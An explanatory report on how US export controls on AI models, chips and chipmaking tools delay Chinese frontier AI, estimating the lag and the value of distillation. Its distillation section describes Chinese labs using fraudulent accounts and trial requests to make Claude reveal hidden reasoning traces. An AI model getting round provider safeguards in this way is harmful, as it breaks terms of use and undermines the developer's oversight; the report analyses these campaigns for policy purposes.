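# Which controls slow a rival's frontier AI most: model access, chips or chipmaking tools

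## What are the three chokepoints, and what is forbidden at each?

An export control is a government rule limiting what companies may sell abroad. The United States has imposed a series of these controls on China, with some help from the Netherlands and Japan. One purpose is to delay China's frontier models, meaning its most capable general-purpose AI models. The natural measure of success is the lag, which is the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and the other doing so.

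A leading country can deny a rival three things along the same supply chain: chipmaking machines, AI chips, and the use of its best models. These are chokepoints because a handful of companies supply nearly everybody with each one, so a refusal is hard to get around.

### From machines to models

Fab tools, the machines used to make chips, account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, or fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a US House subcommittee. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer with light, etching machines cut the pattern into the surface, deposition machines lay down films as thin as a single layer of atoms, and inspection machines find flaws. Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for these tools: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials,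 Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

McGuire, who worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department and wants them stricter, put their share of the most advanced tools at 100 percent. That figure probably makes their hold look more even across types of tool than it is. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, rates Chinese etching and deposition machines as at or near the level that advanced chips require. China has no comparable lithography machine.

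Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, made by ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, pattern most of the layers in every modern chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns because they use light of a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres compared with 193. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which have more than 100,000 parts and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. It has never sold one to China.

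A fab without EUV can still print fairly fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing power, expects this to hold SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least the end of the decade. The nanometre figure names a generation of technology and need not match any measurement on the chip. SMIC's best mass-production process packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, offers one with about 224 million.

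The yield is the share of the pieces of silicon on a wafer that work, and it falls steeply as the pieces get larger. If defects land at random, the yield is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of each piece in square centimetres. If D were 0.2, an invented figure, 45 percent of pieces measuring 400 square millimetres would work, but only 26 percent of those measuring 665. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, went from about the larger size to about the smaller between its 2025 and 2026 flagships, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

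An AI chip, or accelerator, is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the logic die across thousands of tiny wires. Without HBM, the logic die would spend much of its time idle. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

Several companies share control of this link. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC fabricates the logic dies, and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the HBM. According to Epoch AI, a teardown showed that even Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used logic dies from TSMC and memory from the two Korean firms.

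American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000. One Ascend 950 therefore counts as half an H100-equivalent, the unit analysts use to add up different kinds of chips. This comparison is based on rated specifications, and Epoch AI suspects that Huawei's chips do worse than this in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

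Tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in data centres, are used for training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model. Its first stage processes the user's request and takes a lot of arithmetic. Its second stage writes the answer piece by piece and has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so a shortage of HBM can hurt as much as a shortage of logic dies.

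A training run of 10^26 operations, a figure that also appears in the rules below, would take 100,000 H100s about a month, assuming each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run and modify the model without asking anyone. The leading American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore keep the weights of their best models to themselves (such models are called "closed-weight"). They sell the use of these models through apps or through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers. "Model access" covers both having a copy of the weights and using the service. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

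### What the rules forbid in December 2026

Most of the binding rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences. Few are flat bans. Most require the exporter to apply for a licence and set how officials treat the application. Officials nearly always refuse under a "presumption of denial" but may approve under "case-by-case review". The Bureau's foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines depend on American components, the rule could in principle cover nearly every advanced fab tool in the world. But Washington has exempted key allies from the rule for tools and negotiated with them instead.

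For model access, the bar on Chinese customers is company policy. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since July 2024. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

The US wrote a rule restricting exports of model weights but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *AI Diffusion Rule* on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the export control list. According to the law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most destinations and of approval for listed allies such as Australia and Canada.

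Companies had until 15 May 2025 to begin complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule formally remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Lawyers at Pillsbury described companies making their own risk-based decisions about whether to comply, and a senator asked Congress's auditors to examine the legal standing of a withdrawal based on a press release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed the entry for model weights.

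The chip rules have lasted longer. They date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Since 17 November 2023 a seller has also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. When the Diffusion Rule ended, exporters became unsure whether that requirement still held. The Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

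Some changes have loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, along with any other chip that has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. Stronger chips remain under the presumption of denial, including Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300, whose TPP works out at about 54,000. A further rule, of 19 November 2026, requires licences for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

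Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came later. Until December 2024, a Chinese designer that could get its logic dies made at SMIC was free to buy Korean HBM to go with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began requiring licences for certain HBM, including HBM from Korean factories, which use American technology.

The controls on chipmaking tools are the oldest of the three. In 2018 the first Trump administration cut off the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua from American equipment. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2020 it restricted SMIC. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls from single companies to the whole country, and it tightened them in 2023 and 2024. American firms may not sell China certain listed tools needed for advanced chipmaking. If a fab there makes advanced chips, they may not sell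 it any tools or service the machines it already has. They also may not supply parts to most Chinese toolmakers.

The allies' controls are looser than the American ones. McGuire describes their country-wide lists as in line with the American list, but some DUV machines capable of advanced work can still go to China. McGuire and ChinaTalk both say that Dutch and Japanese engineers can still maintain machines inside advanced Chinese fabs.

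All the American rules in force are regulations, which an administration can loosen on its own, as it did for the H200. Congress is considering three bills that would limit that freedom. Chow reported in July on a move to attach them to the annual defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the move on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another, the MATCH Act, would press allies to copy the American rules on chipmaking tools, but it may be delayed until next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

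In the table, "law" includes binding regulations and government licensing decisions.

| What the control covers | Who imposed it, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading American models by Chinese customers | OpenAI, July 2024; Anthropic, wider ban from September 2025 | Company policy |
| Export of closed weights (10^26 operations or more) | US, 15 January 2025; withdrawal announced 13 May 2025; formal repeal 19 November 2026 | Repealed, never enforced |
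| AI chips for China | US, 7 October 2022; Chinese subsidiaries abroad from 17 November 2023; H200 class eased 15 January 2026; large-scale remote use from 19 November 2026 | Law |
| High-bandwidth memory | US, December 2024 | Law |
| American fab tools, servicing and parts | US, single companies from 2018; whole country from October 2022; tighter in 2023 and 2024 | Law |
| Dutch lithography machines | Netherlands, EUV from 2019; the better DUV machines from September 2023 | Law; some DUV sales and most servicing still allowed |
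| Japanese fab tools | Japan, July 2023 | Law; most servicing still allowed |
| MATCH Act, AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act | US Congress, under debate | Bills only |

### Why the three act at different speeds

How soon a refusal hurts a rival depends on what the rival already has. An API customer keeps only the answers it has already collected, so losing access hurts it within weeks. When the developer closes the account, any work that relied on the model stops the same day, and a rival that was collecting answers for distillation starts its next training run without new ones.

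Chips last for years, so if sales stop, the rival can keep training on those it has already bought, but its computing capacity stops growing. The effect shows some months later, when a larger training run is due and the data centre for it is half empty. A stockpile delays the effect further.

A chipmaking tool adds to the rate at which a country can make chips, so the shortfall from a ban on tools builds up differently from the shortfall from a ban on chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on chip sales denies the rival 10,000 chips a month. The rival is short 120,000 chips after one year and 240,000 after two. Now suppose that a ban on tools denies the rival, every month, the machines to make another 1,000 chips a month. The rival is short 1,000 chips in the first month, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 78,000 after one year and 300,000 after two. With other numbers,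 the tool ban's total could overtake the chip ban's sooner, later or never, so this example doesn't show which ban would deny the rival more chips. In the real case, too, the shortfall from a tool ban would grow slowly at first and then faster. It would also start late, because a fab needs time to install its machines and raise its yield, and each wafer then spends months in production.

The Dutch refusal to allow exports of EUV machines to China had very little effect on SMIC in 2019, because the company was only just starting on 14-nanometre chips, which do not need EUV. Seven years later, it is the main reason SMIC fits half as many transistors as TSMC into a square millimetre.

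Among the tool controls, a ban on servicing could stop a fab much sooner than a ban on selling it new machines, because lithography and etching machines need constant adjustment and new parts from the manufacturer's engineers. ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect the machines to stop working within a year without this support. The newsletter doubts this because most of the engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese and could keep doing the work for another employer.

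## How far behind are Chinese models, and how does lost computing power become lost time?

Analysts measure the lag between two countries in two directions. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had what the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that published figures usually give the backward-looking lag, because estimating the forward-looking one requires forecasting the follower's computing power, talent and methods. The two lags are equal if both countries keep improving at the same steady pace. If the leader has just sped up, the forward-looking lag can be long even when the backward-looking one is short.

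### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most estimates of the lag start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because nearly every model fails it at first and the best models get nearly everything right within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to combine many short-lived benchmarks into one lasting scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method.

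The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which sets how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50 percent. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and s = 0.2, a model at 160 would score 88 percent and one at 170 would score 98 percent. A program searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The fit also determines how much each benchmark counts, but people still choose which benchmarks to include.

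Epoch AI sets the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. American models therefore gained about 1.5 points a month over that period.

By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. Between late July and early December 2025, the leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's table all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. Because the Chinese scores didn't improve, the lag grew by a month every month. The lag shrinks suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out, so a figure taken on release day makes it look smaller than it usually is.

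The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the comparison is between open and closed models. Eight points in four months is two points a month, up from 1.5 in 2024 and 2025, so a month of lag now probably represents more progress than it used to.

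### Kimi K3 as a test case

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Until then, estimates had usually put China six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

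scaling01 worked out the lag on two indexes. One was the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and the other was the ECI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a third, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis makes that one too, but builds it with item response theory so that Artificial Analysis can compare models released years apart. The forward-looking figures count from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, then its strongest model.

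| How the lag is measured | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Backward, Intelligence Index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 | scaling01 |
| Backward, Progress Index, from release of the weights | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Backward, estimated ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Backward, estimated ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 | scaling01 |
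| Forward, to match Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 | scaling01 |
| Forward, to match Mythos Preview, on the Chinese trend as a whole | 11 | scaling01 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results of its own, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, Moonshot's list has no tests of hacking or of very long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

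Government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 is far behind the best American models at hacking. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 software flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The assessment is preliminary and doesn't convert the gap into months.

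Moonshot also ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, which thezvi notes typically means producing far more text per question than the American models do in similar tests. A model that needs more computation for the same answer is further behind than its score suggests, especially in a country short of chips.

The ECI figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3. From the results then available, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At two points a month, that interval alone covers about two months of progress. The Mythos Preview figure is even less certain, because scaling01 had to convert it from a different version of the index that Anthropic uses. Even so, the ECI estimate is the better guide to general capability. The Intelligence Index is closer to what a paying programmer would notice, and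 scaling01 describes it as a measure of everyday usefulness.

The longest figures in the table are due to models that companies hold back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Dating American capability by public releases leaves out those months. scaling01 suggests that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back better models.

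There are two reasons to doubt this. First, holding models back is nothing new. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, whereas the wait for Fable 5 was about 114 days even if Mythos was ready by mid-February. Second, Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models scaling01 had in mind, came out at the start of September, and Moonshot matched it on the Progress Index about two months later.

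### Measurements since the summer

That match came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November. Raschka found that the model was 64 days behind on that day. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no Chinese open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 93-day figure does not measure how long Moonshot will need to gain the remaining 31 points.

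The forward-looking lag can now be measured for an earlier model, Fable 5. It came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed its score on the Progress Index on 4 November at the latest, so Chinese developers took no more than 148 days, or about five months, to match it. That is more than twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag of 64 days. It also suggests that scaling01's forecast, which had Moonshot matching Mythos Preview on 23 December, was slightly too late, since scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with nearly the same ECI score. This is only a rough check because it mixes two indexes.

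Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The British institute has put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to the news site The Decoder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek's own researchers internally estimated the lag at roughly three to six months. For publicly available models in late 2026, three to six months seems about right, but the full lag would be longer if the American companies have much stronger unreleased models.

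Some widely repeated figures measure gaps in scores rather than time. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Fortune (2026), found the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind in March on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The gap was 39 Arena points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. In October, *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 金融界, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May. It compared DeepSeek's 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's 83.4. Percentages like these don't translate into months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. On the invented benchmark above, going from 88 to 98 percent takes ten points of capability, or nearly seven months of progress at the 2024–25 pace.

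### Turning lost computing power into months

Comparing export controls requires the marginal effect of each, meaning how much later a rival reaches a given level of capability because of that control. A measured lag doesn't isolate this effect, because China might have trailed without any controls, and a lag that shrinks while they are in force might have shrunk faster without them.

The usual way to estimate this is through effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it. Suppose a rival's effective compute grows by a factor g every year. A control then divides it by k, and growth carries on at the old rate. The rival gets back to where it would have been once it has grown by a factor of k, which takes d years, where g^d = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

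d = ln k / ln g

With g = 12, a threefold cut causes a delay of 1.10 / 2.48 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months. A tenfold cut causes a delay of 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of computing power, equal proportional cuts cause equal delays. Cutting the rival from 100 units to 33 delays it by about 5 months, and cutting it again from 33 to 11 adds another 5, even though the second cut removes 22 units and the first removes 67. A control that removes a modest number of chips can therefore matter a great deal if other controls have already made chips scarce.

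The value of 12 is an assumption that multiplies fourfold yearly growth in the computing power behind the largest models by threefold yearly growth in efficiency. The training estimates in Epoch AI's table allow a rough check. GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) took about 3.5 × 10^26, which is growth of 4.3 times a year. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's computation and scored 11 ECI points higher. If it had only equalled GPT-4, efficiency would have grown about 2.5 times a year, so the true rate was higher.

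Multiplying the two rates gives a g of at least 10 or 11. Three models are too few to estimate g precisely, and the pace may have changed since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found efficiency gains that were faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them, so values above 12 deserve serious consideration. Twelve is still a sensible working figure, and the table gives the months lost for other values.

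| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Twofold cut | Threefold cut | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |
| 12 | 3.3 months | 5.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 4.4 months | 9.2 months |
| 40 | 2.3 months | 3.6 months | 7.5 months |

The delay is not very sensitive to g. From the top row to the bottom one, g rises almost sevenfold and the delay falls by about half. When growth is faster, the same cut in computing power causes a shorter delay, although more progress happens in each month.

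The formula predicts a longer lag than the one observed. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If effective compute differed by the same ratio, Zhipu should have been at least 11 months behind OpenAI. But Cloutier and colleagues found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on their set of agent benchmarks after six months. A six-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage in effective compute of about 3.5 times, so something made up for the remaining factor of three.

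Several things could explain why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts. A follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover, and it may have distilled the leader's models. American companies also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, which doesn't improve their next model. And the benchmarks may overstate GLM-5.2's abilities, since Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can train specifically for public tests. This is only one pair of companies, but it suggests that the formula overstates the delay when it is applied to raw spending on chips.

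### A fixed lag or a growing one

The formula applies to a control that lowers the rival's effective compute once. The resulting lag stays constant as long as growth continues at the old rate. A control that lowers the growth rate itself causes a lag that keeps widening. If growth falls from g to h, then after t years the rival is t × (1 − ln h / ln g) years behind its original path.

Suppose a control slows the rival's growth from 12-fold a year to 8-fold. The rival loses 2 months by the end of the first year, 6 by the end of the third and 10 by the end of the fifth. A single threefold cut sets it back 5.3 months immediately but adds no further delay, so the slowdown causes the longer delay after about 2.7 years. These are backward-looking lags. The forward-looking lag after five years of the slowdown would be nearly 12 months, because the rival has to close the gap at its slower pace.

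If the rival's computing power stopped growing altogether but its methods still became three times as efficient each year, it would lose 6.7 months every year. It would lose more than that only if it also lost chips it already has or its research slowed.

### What the formula leaves out

Research would probably slow down, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The two parts of g are therefore not independent. Suppose a one-time threefold cut in chips also reduced the rival's yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 2.5. Yearly growth would fall from 12 times to 10, and the rival would lose almost another month each year on top of the original five months.

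Rationing can reduce the delay. A rival that uses 30 percent of its chips to train its best model could lose two thirds of its chips and still train the same model on time, by giving that job 90 percent of what remained. It would have very little left for experiments and customers, though, and the next model would suffer. A lag in months also doesn't capture how much a country can use its models. scaling01 points out that with fewer or older chips, a country can run fewer copies of an equally good model, and run them more slowly.

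The formula also assumes smooth growth, but scaling01 counts two possible breaks in the trend over about five years. The first came in autumn 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the second came in November 2025 with better agents. Cloutier and colleagues say the gap moves in cycles, as one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it was done. They found that open models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which they take as the start of the agent era. Neither model resulted from compute alone, and a chip shortage would not necessarily have delayed the copying by as much as the formula predicts.

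Finally, the formula assumes that the rival's growth is all its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. If much of China's growth comes from the American part, an American slowdown would slow China too, and China would take longer to close the gap than today's three to six months suggests. If most of it is homegrown, China could catch up in about that time.

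## How much does distillation from American models help?

Of all the ways Chinese developers draw on the United States, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because it may contribute a lot and looks fixable. American companies distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, and Reuters notes that the practice is legal and common elsewhere too, in a review of Chinese documents that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The dispute is about Chinese labs that train on American models in violation of the terms of use, and about how much further behind those labs would be if they couldn't.

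### How a lab trains on another model's answers

A lab starts with prompts, or requests that cover the skill it wants its model to learn. It can write them itself, have the stronger model write them, or reuse what its own customers have typed. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude.

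The lab sends its prompts to the stronger model, or teacher, and saves the answers. It also wants the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working through a problem, because an answer alone doesn't show the weaker model, or student, how to reach it. American companies hide or summarise these traces, so the labs look for other ways to get the reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

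Next the lab throws out the bad examples. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code, and a model can score work that has no single right answer. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had captured from Claude. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days in June 2026.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The student is given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's response, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A program compares this prediction with the teacher's token, adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely, and repeats the process for the next token. The student learns the teacher's habits as well as its skills, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude.

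The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. The teacher can judge which attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek having Claude grade answers against a written list of criteria. Labs also collect tasks, sometimes tens of thousands, for the student to practise on.

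Distillation can use small amounts of data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

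The word "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose method needs something an API doesn't supply. Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it knows. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 0.6, "falls" 0.3 and "stays" 0.1. The 2015 method trains the student to match all three numbers, by minimising

−Σ p(x) × log q(x)

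where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. A lab that sees only the finished text knows that the teacher picked "rises", so it minimises −log q("rises") instead. With enough samples the two methods would agree on average, because "falls" would turn up three times in ten. But each sample carries less information than the full set of probabilities, so the lab needs more of them. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what labs do today.

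### How much Chinese labs have collected

Most of the known figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these labs and supports export controls. In February 2026 it accused three of them of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's September report covered seven labs and gave counts for five. SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax had set up a service reselling access to Claude and OpenAI's models through a shell company.

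| Lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | February |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | February |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | September |
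| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | September |

The rows can't be added into a total, because Alibaba's two periods overlap and the others differ in length. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. The counts also leave out other American models. OpenAI and Google reported extraction campaigns against their models in February, according to Just Security.

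Even so, DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, nearly six times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

Not every exchange becomes a training example. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had.

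Lambert converted the February volumes into tokens to judge whether they were large. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable, so the two labs had enough for a very large set. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That probably overstates the useful text by a lot, because a coding agent's request usually repeats much of the session so far.

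DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have been enough to matter, although Lambert dismissed them as too few. At 25,000 tokens each, they would total 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to their value, and a modest number of well-chosen reasoning traces may provide most of the benefit of distillation.

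### What distillation is worth in computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer might overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. One is to invent better methods faster than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that this favours poorer labs, because testing new methods takes chips and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

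Followers can also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months, and several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own within months. But the leaders can copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

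If copying saves a company most of its research, the company should need fewer experiments and have more of its computing power left for final training runs. Epoch AI checked this against the accounts MiniMax and Zhipu published when they went public. MiniMax's spending fitted the pattern but Zhipu's didn't, so the comparison was largely inconclusive.

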